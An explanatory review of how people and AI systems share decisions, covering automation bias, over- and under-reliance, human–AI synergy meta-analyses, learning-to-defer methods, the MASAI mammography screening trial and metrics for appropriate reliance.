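# Sharing decisions between people and AI systems, and the risk that people defer to the machine

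## What it means to share a decision with a machine

People and AI systems share a decision when both contribute to it. Doctors prescribe drugs while software checks each order, bank officers rule on loans that a model has already scored, and programmers hand whole tasks to AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Researchers have studied such arrangements since about 1960, at first mostly in cockpits and process plants as human–automation interaction, and lately as human–AI collaboration. They want to know how to divide the decision, how far people follow the machine, and whether the two together do better than either would alone. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz note in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) that combinations frequently fail to beat the better of the two.

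Designers often try to make a machine safe by having it defer to people, but this safeguard does not work if those people habitually defer to the machine.

### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is advice, where the machine offers a recommendation, a score or a warning and a person decides. For example, prescribing software warns that two drugs interact, and the doctor keeps the order or changes it. The machine affects the outcome only through the person's response to its output, so the person's habits of trust and attention matter as much as the software's accuracy.

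A person and a machine can also divide the work by case or by step. A program might report on the clear-cut X-rays and pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist, or a person might decide what a piece of software should do and leave an agent to write it. The radiologist may never see the X-rays that the program kept, so the rule for passing cases over matters a great deal. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) discusses this as delegation, and requires that the mechanism determine when control should change hands and that the handover go smoothly.

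In the third arrangement, the person and the machine act on the same task at once, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both apply force to one steering wheel. Engineers call this shared control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) contrasts it with cooperative control, in which each party handles its own subtasks, and notes the added problem that in shared control the two must synchronise their actions from moment to moment. Driving researchers disagree about whether shared control is the better choice. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, compare it with traded control, in which the car drives itself for a stretch and then returns control to the driver. Traded control divides the work by time, and the handover problem is most urgent there.

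A person is commonly said to be "in the loop" if they take part in most or all of the control decisions, and "on the loop" if they supervise and take over only when the system fails or something unexpected happens. These terms describe a person's assigned role, which may differ from what they do. For example, a clerk who must approve every recommendation is formally in the loop, but if they approve several hundred a day without reading them, they are doing less than a supervisor would.

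### Deference in two directions

Deference means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own. People can defer to machines, and machines can defer to people. A machine's "judgement" here means only the option its calculations rank highest and implies nothing about an inner life. For example, a navigation app defers to the driver when it drops the route it ranked highest because the driver has picked another, while a driver who knows a better road but follows the app anyway is deferring to the app.

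Lawyers have begun to care about whether the person or the AI leads in joint work, because liability may depend on it. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for how courts should treat harm involving AI agents, separates joint work in which the AI follows a person's instructions from joint work in which a person follows the AI's. When the AI follows, the person controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". The leading example involves an agent and a major sponsorship commitment, and the legal question is whether the person had shared in planning that step or the agent had chosen it without consulting anyone. In the example of the person following, a court filing relied on legal authorities an AI had generated. The system supplied the substance, and the person's role was to carry it out or refuse. Because the lead can change within a single piece of work, the proposal would have courts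 use the interaction log to classify the relevant segment rather than the whole incident.

Deferring to a machine can be reasonable, as it is when most people defer to a calculator. It becomes a problem when people's deference doesn't match the machine's reliability. Over-reliance is following machine advice that is wrong, or following it more than its reliability warrants. Under-reliance is rejecting machine advice that is right, or using it less than its reliability warrants. The older literature calls these "misuse" and "disuse", following Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished them from "use" and from "abuse", which is imposing automation without regard for the people it affects.

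Each definition has two halves because researchers score reliance both in single cases and as a policy over many cases. In a single case, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an incorrect recommendation and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. The two scores can conflict, because someone who sensibly follows a very good adviser will sometimes accept a mistake. Both should cover both kinds of failure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people work with AI, requires scoring whether people catch AI errors together with whether they leave correct output alone. Otherwise a person who rejected everything would get a perfect score for catching errors. The paper also adds a skill that neither score measures, knowing which decisions are one's own to make, however confidently the AI offers to make them.

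*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several reasons people under-rely on AI systems: they overestimate their own ability, distrust machines because of past errors, find the systems hard to interpret, or dislike automation. People who over-rely typically do not intend to offload responsibility. Trust plays a part in both, but it is different from reliance. A person with a deadline may follow advice they do not much trust because doing so saves time.

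### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is a person's tendency to use an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the standard wording from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using the cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Over-reliance is one possible result of this tendency.

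Deferring to a machine produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong cue from the machine, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it and the person assumed all was well. Errors of omission are easier to overlook because there is no bad advice to point to afterwards.

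Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an early experiment in which 80 students worked through simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong directions for six others.

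Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aid also gave six wrong directions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and 23.1% followed all six, although a correct reading was on the screen in front of them.

In the same study, the group with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events against 83.68 for the group without. Its members also underestimated the aid, guessing that it was about 81% reliable in announcing events when the true figure was 94%. So a machine can raise the total score while adding mistakes that people working alone hardly ever make, and people can follow a machine into error even when they believe it is less reliable than it is. These results may not apply to pilots, because the participants were students doing a laboratory task, and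 continuous tracking left them little attention for checking.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared prescribing with and without computer alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. Participants missed 28.7% more errors when the software failed to give a needed alert than they did with no software, and they also acted on false alerts.

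According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people defer to AI systems either because they overlook signs that something is wrong or because they think the system's judgment is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts is a strong predictor of this deference. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, which suggests that designers can reduce it.

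### Expected utility

Arguments about who should decide often rest on a piece of arithmetic called expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Suppose a monitoring program at a factory reports that a pump is sound, and that nine in ten such reports are right. Running a sound pump for the day is worth 10 units, running a faulty one costs 50, and stopping the pump is worth 0. The expected utility of running it is then

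0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4

Running the pump has an expected utility of 4 and stopping it has a utility of 0, so the factory should run it if it has only the report to go on. If an engineer can first inspect the pump, free of charge, and stop it whenever it is faulty, the loss of 50 disappears and the expected utility rises to 9, so the inspection is worth 5 units. But an engineer who sees "sound" on the screen and signs without looking won't stop a faulty pump. The expected utility falls back to 4, and the factory gets no benefit from the human check in its procedures. Designs for machines that stay unsure of what a person wants use similar arithmetic, with the person's wishes in place of the condition of the pump.

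### From symbiosis to levels of automation

People hoped for a productive partnership with computers before most of the technology existed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported tracking his own working hours and finding that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by hunting for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements. He proposed that computers take over this work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. He did not expect the arrangement to last for ever, because machines might in time outdo the brain at most things, but he thought that could take 10 years or 500.

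*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced the field's ten levels of automation. They range from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. The levels in between include a computer that suggests an option, one that acts if the person approves, and one that acts unless the person stops it in time.

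In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined the work that automation leaves to people. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators' skills fade without use, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Nobody can stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. If the computer is there because it makes better decisions than the operator, an operator who must check its decisions has "an impossible task". At one plant, operators resisted by switching the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

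A single scale of automation is poorly suited to describing a machine that gathers all the information but makes no decisions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. For example, prescribing software that reads every order and flags conflicts automates the first two functions heavily and leaves the other two to the doctor.

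### Who decides what in 2026

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) still starts from the four functions in working out how researchers should share their work with AI. It pairs them with Ben Shneiderman's argument that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. People's preferences seem to support Shneiderman's argument. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) examined what people want from AI agents and found that wanting the AI to lead was associated with wanting more automation, but wanting to collaborate with it was not. The paper proposes measuring separately how much of a task the AI performs, how involved the person stays, and how much the AI directs the activity.

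Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes how people shared decisions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. According to a model's analysis of the transcripts, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each instruction from a person typically led to around ten actions by the agent, and sometimes to more than a hundred.

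## Deciding whether to share a decision and how to divide it

An organisation considering whether to have a person and a machine share a decision needs to measure how well the person does alone, how well the machine does alone, and how well the two do together, all on the same kind of case. Suppose a loan officer judges 70% of applications correctly alone and 78% with a model's help. The model improves the officer's decisions, but if it judges 85% correctly by itself, the bank would make more correct decisions by using the model alone.

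Researchers call it augmentation when a person and a machine together do better than the person alone, and synergy when they do better than either does alone. The bank gets 8 points of augmentation but no synergy, because the pair does 7 points worse than the model alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%. Without that last figure, the trial would have looked like evidence that the model was poor at diagnosis.

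### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the experiments that included all three measurements. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effects. They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

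The combinations performed better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures the experimenters chose, using the stronger one alone would usually have been better.

Results varied widely between experiments, and two features of the experiments explain part of the variation. One is the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the effect on synergy was −0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19, but this estimate came from only 34 effects and was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two types of task was significant.

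The other feature is whether the person or the machine was better alone. Pairs outperformed both parties when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine when the machine was better (g = −0.54). Some of this difference arises because each pair is compared with its better member. When that is the person, any advice that helps at all will put the pair ahead. When it is the machine, the pair has to beat the machine, even though the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that people who are better at the task may be better at telling when to trust the machine. Explanations and confidence displays, which had taken up much of the field's effort, made no detectable difference to synergy.

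These experiments are now dated, since they mostly tested older software that classified or predicted. There were early hints that the loss might fade. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on supervising AI systems, notes that the loss disappears when the 2024 analysis is limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most gave participants little chance to learn how to work with the machine. Studies that told people how their decisions had turned out showed somewhat higher synergy, though the paper calls this result tentative.

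The loss has not faded. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a meta-analysis of generative AI that AI agents carry out and keep updating. By October 2026 it held 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The synergy figure uses only 171 effects from 54 experiments, because fewer than one effect in ten came with a measurement of the machine alone. Without the outlying experiments, synergy is −0.20. The confidence intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown.

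The new synthesis has its own weaknesses. It includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so the experiments it covers used weaker models than those available in late 2026. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, a common sign that journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. The agents can also misread papers. When a model from another company rechecked samples of 30 papers, its decisions matched 90% of the original decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts.

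The most useful result for anyone designing a shared decision is that experiments showed more augmentation and more synergy when the person and the machine handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, but only three of its experiments had fixed in advance who did which part. The newer finding is still weak evidence, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for their number, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Most pairs also leave much of their combined potential unused, which is an independent reason to take the finding seriously.

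### How much a pair could gain

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports one experiment on three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The 225 participants, recruited online, each judged 30 cases. The researchers told those who had an AI's help that it was 90% accurate, but drew 10 of the 30 cases from groups on which it did much worse. Vaccaro and colleagues use two of the tasks to illustrate their reversal. The first three rows of the table below give the results, and the other rows give the best that any pair could have done.

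| | Fake reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Machine alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |
| Ceiling, independent errors | 88% | 95% |
| Ceiling, errors correlated at 0.3 | 81% | 90% |
| Ceiling, errors overlapping completely | 73% | 81% |

The ceiling is the score of an imaginary referee who always picks whichever party is right. The referee fails only when both are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is one error rate times the other:

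Fake reviews: 0.45 × 0.27 = 0.12, so the ceiling is 88%

Birds: 0.19 × 0.27 = 0.05, so the ceiling is 95%

Real errors are seldom independent. A blurred photograph is hard for everyone, and a model that learned from human labels can pick up human mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the general formula. If h is the person's error rate, m the machine's, and r the correlation between their errors, then

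P(both wrong) = hm + r√(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))

When r = 0, the chance that both are wrong about a review is the product of their error rates, 12%, and the ceiling is 88%. When r = 0.3, that chance rises to 19% and the ceiling drops to 81%. In the worst case, the weaker party is wrong on every case the stronger one gets wrong. The referee then can't correct any of the stronger party's errors, so the ceiling is the stronger party's own score.

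*Tool and Trainer?*, a 2025 study of cancer diagnosis, measured how much shared mistakes reduce the benefit of combining people's judgments. Without AI, participants were right 67.8% of the time on average. Majority votes among them were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. Shared mistakes therefore eliminated about two thirds of the possible gain. Combining people with language models seems to have the same problem. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how different the errors of people and models must be for combining them to help, and reports that current models do not meet this condition on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to err differently from people helped little.

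A high ceiling also doesn't help a pair that cannot tell who is right. If they settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, their accuracy is the average of their separate scores, which would be 64% for the reviews and 77% for the birds. The actual pairs did better. If errors were independent, as assumed earlier, exactly one party would have been right on 48% of the reviews, and a joint score of 69% means that people chose the right answer in about 60% of those cases. Always accepting the AI's answer would have been right in 69% of them. With the birds, exactly one party would have been right on 36% of the pictures. People chose the right answer in about 86% of those cases, while always keeping their own answer would have been right in 61%. These figures are rough, because each condition had only about 25 participants and an AI's suggestion may lead a person to an answer that neither would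 have given alone, but they fit the idea that people who know the task are better judges of advice.

Suppose two parties each give a probability for a yes-or-no question, and both are calibrated, so that things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into one answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule nearly always follows the same party. The theorem leaves room for a guarantee in one arrangement, where one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors. A rule that goes beyond this needs information about how the two parties perform on the cases in question.

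### Learning to defer

A designer can collect that information and use it to train a system to decide which cases to answer and which to pass to a person. This is called learning to defer. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced it under that name in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag strengthened its mathematical basis in 2020.

The ideal rule is short. Pass case x to the person when

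P(person right on x) − c > P(machine right on x)

where c is the cost of the person's time, in the same units as accuracy. If c is 0.05, the designer will spend the person's time on a case only if it buys more than five extra correct answers per hundred. Suppose the machine has a 90% chance of being right about an X-ray. A radiologist with a 98% chance should get it, because 98 − 5 = 93. A radiologist with a 94% chance should not, because 94 − 5 = 89.

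Many systems use a cruder rule and pass on any case where the machine's confidence is low, regardless of how well the person would do. A machine with only 60% confidence should still keep the case if the person would do no better than a coin toss. The case should sometimes go to the person even when the machine's confidence is 90%, as with the first radiologist.

To apply the rule, the system needs past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer. Training then penalises the system for each of the machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and for each of the person's mistakes, plus c, on the cases it passes. A machine trained this way can do poorly on cases the person handles well and specialise in the rest. Guo and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that finding the best combination of machine and passing rule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves it quickly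 in general. Mozannar and Sontag contributed a substitute penalty that ordinary training can minimise and that leads to the ideal rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

Later work has mostly dropped the assumption of a single person who never changes and is always available. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) covers choosing among several experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts with a backlog of cases, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lets the system send advice along with the case. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the system learns while it works. One of its tests used small images and three experts simulated from real people's labels. Each expert was reliable on only four of the ten kinds of object, and each query to an expert carried a penalty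 of 0.05. The system learned to send images to suitable experts, whereas the baseline deferred whenever its confidence was below 50% and chose the expert at random.

The weak point of all such systems is their estimate of the person. Suppose a system learned that a radiologist is right 95% of the time on some kind of scan, that the machine is right 88% of the time, and that c is 5 points. It passes those scans to the radiologist, since 95 minus 5 is 90, which is higher than 88. Late in a long shift, the radiologist's accuracy falls to 85%. Each passed scan is now worth 80, 8 points less than if the machine had read it, but the system keeps passing them because its estimate dates from last year. The same problem arises when a trainee replaces an experienced reader. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses people whose performance changes over time, and it cites a method from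 the same year that allows for fatigue.

The machine can also change how people judge. The rule assumes that the person judges independently, but a radiologist who sees the machine's answer and adopts it is only as likely to be right as the machine. The hospital has then paid c without gaining any accuracy.

### Independent answers and a tie-breaker

One way to protect a person's own judgement is to collect it before they see the machine's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure that does this and needs no training data. A person and a machine judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the machine's answer either, decides. This amounts to a majority vote in which the third voter is consulted only to break a tie.

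They compared the procedure with ordinary advice on ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, news headlines and rearrest predictions. The procedure did better on every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It did better because people relied too little on the machine, which is surprising given how much researchers in this field worry about over-reliance. When people had reached a wrong answer and the machine offered the right one, they switched only 34% of the time. An independent tie-breaker chose the machine's answer in 71% of such cases.

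The tie-breaker rejected only 47% of the machine's errors, while advised people rejected 80%. The tie-breaking procedure still did better overall because the machine was right 77% of the time. On a task where machine errors are rare but disastrous, the same rejection rates would be a reason to prefer advice.

If person and machine err independently and both people have accuracy p, while the machine has accuracy q, the procedure is right with probability

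pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

The three terms cover the case where the first person and the machine are both right, and the two cases where one of them is wrong and the tie-breaker chooses correctly. When p and q are both 80%, the result is about 90%, but the result is poor when people are bad at the task. On one of the ten datasets, a set of hotel reviews, people scored 51% and the machine 87%. The formula gives 69% for that dataset, far below the machine alone.

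The procedure takes more work, since between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second person. Berger and colleagues simulated it by pairing decisions that people had already made without AI, so the figures don't capture how people might behave differently if they knew how the system worked. For example, a first reader might take less care knowing there is a tie-breaker.

### A screening programme that let a score set the number of readers

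The best real-world test of a divided decision is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. An AI system first gave half of the scans a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores. The system also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, but readers were told to switch the marks on only at the end of their own reading.

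Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the results from the screening visit in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Only 7.2% of the scans in the AI group scored 10, so that group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the nearly equal-sized group screened without AI. Radiologists found 338 cancers with the system and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 with the system and 765 without it.

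Screening can pick up growths that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not automatically good. A better test is how many cancers come to light between screening rounds, after a scan that seemed clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial showed, as it had set out to, that the new arrangement was at most 20% worse on this measure, but it did not show that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

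The radiologists had instructions to call back women whose scans the machine placed in roughly the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues credit this freedom to disagree with the machine for the low rate of false alarms.

Strictly speaking, MASAI did not use learning to defer. The score measures the risk of cancer, and the rule does not estimate how good a particular radiologist is. Every scan also still had at least one human reader. The system set how many human readings each scan got, which averaged about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07. This is a cautious way to divide the work, and it suits a task in which nearly all cases are harmless.

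The trial had no group in which the machine read alone, so it can show an improvement over the usual two readers but not synergy. It changed both the number of readers and the help each reader got, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from the advice. All the scans came from one Swedish region, one make of mammography machine and one AI product. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

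A threshold can also shift when the supplier updates the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial mammography model on past scans. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found, and the newer one to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers with the top score hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update looks like an improvement here, but a clinic that sends top-scoring scans to two readers would divide its cases differently once the update was installed, without having decided to.

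### Mixed groups of doctors and models

Diagnosing a patient from a description is a more open problem than reading a mammogram, because there are tens of thousands of possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors and language models do better when their answers are pooled. It used 2,133 written cases from an online training platform, for which doctors had already submitted 40,762 diagnoses, mostly as ranked lists. The researchers gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

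A program then translated every answer into a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. It gave each diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and multiplied those points by a weight for how accurate the list's source had been on other cases. The diagnosis with the highest total became the group's first choice.

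Adding a model to a doctor or a group of doctors almost always improved the result. Adding a single doctor also improved every model's result, even though four of the five models outperformed the average doctor. The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, and adding a doctor still improved their combined result.

The gain came from doctors and models making different errors. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual doctor had named it, most often in first place. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong disease, whereas two models did so more often. Because there are so many possible diseases, wrong answers are spread out and earn few points each, while points for the right answer add up. Yes-or-no questions lack this protection, because two parties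 who are both wrong must have given the same answer. This is one reason to be careful about applying the result to decisions such as whether to grant a loan.

These groups were simulated, and no doctor saw a model's answer. Editors had also picked the cases partly for their teaching value, which probably left out many easy ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the gain as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The models' age is a bigger concern, since they date from 2023 and early 2024 and those of late 2026 are far stronger. A stronger model misses fewer diagnoses, and those it still misses may be the ones doctors also miss. The study would be easy to repeat with current models. Until someone does, it is better evidence for pooling independent answers in general than for the size of the benefit today.

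### When the machine is better on every case

If a machine improves until it is more likely than the person to be right on every kind of case, the rule for learning to defer never passes a case to the person, even if the person's time is free. If only average accuracy matters, the person should then stop deciding.

Even when the machine has a better chance of being right on every case, the person can still add something, because the machine will sometimes be wrong where the person is right. Say the machine is right 95% of the time and the person 85%, with independent errors. Over 10,000 cases the machine makes 500 mistakes, and the person has the right answer to 425 of them. But those 425 are hard to find, because the person also disagrees with the machine in 1,425 cases where the machine is right. Someone who overruled it at every disagreement would introduce more than three times as many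 errors as they corrected. Overruling makes sense only when the person has a specific and strong reason to think this answer is wrong, and Peng and colleagues found a guarantee for that arrangement.

Having a person review the machine's answers makes most sense where a few errors do far more harm than the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues give bail decisions and radiology as examples, and suggest scoring such systems by the expected loss from their errors instead of by average accuracy. Suppose a machine makes 500 mistakes, of which 5 cause a loss of 200 units each and the other 495 cause a loss of 1 unit each, for a total of 1,495. A reviewer who stops four of the five worst mistakes but wrongly blocks 100 good answers, at a loss of 1 unit each, reduces the total to 795. The number of wrong outcomes rises from 500 to 596, so average accuracy falls, but the reviewer is still worth having if the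 reviewing costs less than 700 units.

Some of the work depends on value judgements rather than accuracy. Someone has to decide that a missed disaster counts for 200 and a false alarm for 1, or that a case scoring 10 gets a second reader and a case scoring 9 does not. Comparing the person's accuracy with the machine's assumes that everyone agrees on what a right answer is. A laboratory can settle whether a tumour was diagnosed correctly, but people may disagree about what criminal sentence to impose, who should get a school place or whether to give a treatment with bad side effects. A machine's record on past cases cannot establish whose view should count. Some laws also require a person to stay involved, however accurate the machine is.

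However, reviewing is hard to do well. In the example, a disaster occurs once in 2,000 cases, and the cases in between lead the reviewer to believe that the machine can be left alone. As Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can stay attentive for long when so little happens.

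## Telling justified deference from over-reliance

A reviewer who disagrees with a machine has to choose between two answers before anyone knows which is right. Whether it was reasonable to follow the machine depends on how likely it was to be right, given what the reviewer could have known at the time, and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The outcome of a single case is a poor guide to whether the choice was reasonable, because a reasonable choice can still turn out to be wrong.

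### How often the machine is right when the two disagree

Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and a machine 85% of the time. Their errors are independent, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. They can disagree in two ways:

Machine right, person wrong: 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255

Person right, machine wrong: 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105

They disagree in 36% of cases, and in those cases the probability that the machine is right is

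0.255 / (0.255 + 0.105) = 0.71

This is lower than 85% because the person's disagreement is some evidence against the machine's answer. A person with no other information should still follow the machine, and will be wrong in 29% of the disagreements.

Without even odds, the chance that the machine is right depends on which answer it gives. Suppose a disease affects one patient in ten, and the doctor and the machine are each as accurate on the sick as on the healthy. When they disagree, the machine is right only 21% of the time if it diagnoses the disease, but 96% of the time if it doesn't. People often neglect base rates like this one-in-ten figure, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that this habit may compound the errors of a biased system.

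Shared errors raise the 71% figure, as the following table shows. The middle column uses the formula for correlated errors from the previous section.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.3 | Person shares every machine error |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 36% | 26% | 15% |
| Machine right when they disagree | 71% | 79% | 100% |
| Both right when they agree | 93% | 87% | 82% |

The machine's 15-point lead comes entirely from cases where it and the person disagree. When they share more errors, they disagree less often, and the machine's lead in those disagreements is larger. Someone who tends to make the same mistakes as the machine therefore has less reason to overrule it, and also less reason to feel reassured when it agrees with them.

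Private knowledge can instead justify overruling the machine. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient stopped taking a drug last week, but the patient's record does not show it. If the doctor is right 95% of the time in such cases and the machine still 85%, the machine is right in only 23% of their disagreements, and the doctor should overrule it. The choice to defer should depend on each party's accuracy on cases like the one at hand. A machine can help people judge this by showing how confident it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence is a better guide to when it is wrong.

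Real disagreements are somewhat less one-sided than the example. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the machine alone was right in 21% of all cases and the person alone in 13%, so the machine was right in about 62% of disagreements. People who saw its advice settled about 52% of those disagreements correctly, compared with the 62% they would have got by always following the machine and the 38% by never following it.

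### What the usual scores leave out

Researchers usually record a person's first answer, show the machine's advice and then record the final answer. With a yes-or-no question, each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible results. Of the 22 experiments covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten scored only the advice and the final answer. Another ten also scored the first answer, using a scheme that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023).

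| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Score from advice and final answer | Score under Schemmer and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
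| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The simpler method counts the top row as over-reliance even though the person had already made the mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the machine or on themselves. They turn the other four rows into two ratios:

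Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice / times the first answer was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer / times the first answer was right and the advice wrong

An experiment measured these ratios in 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. People who saw only the program's advice scored 29.6% on relative AI reliance and 71.9% on relative self-reliance. Among those who also saw which words had influenced the program, relative AI reliance was 38.9% and relative self-reliance was about the same, at 69.5%.

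When people disagreed with wrong advice, they switched to it 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the other 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people rejected right advice at nearly the same rate.

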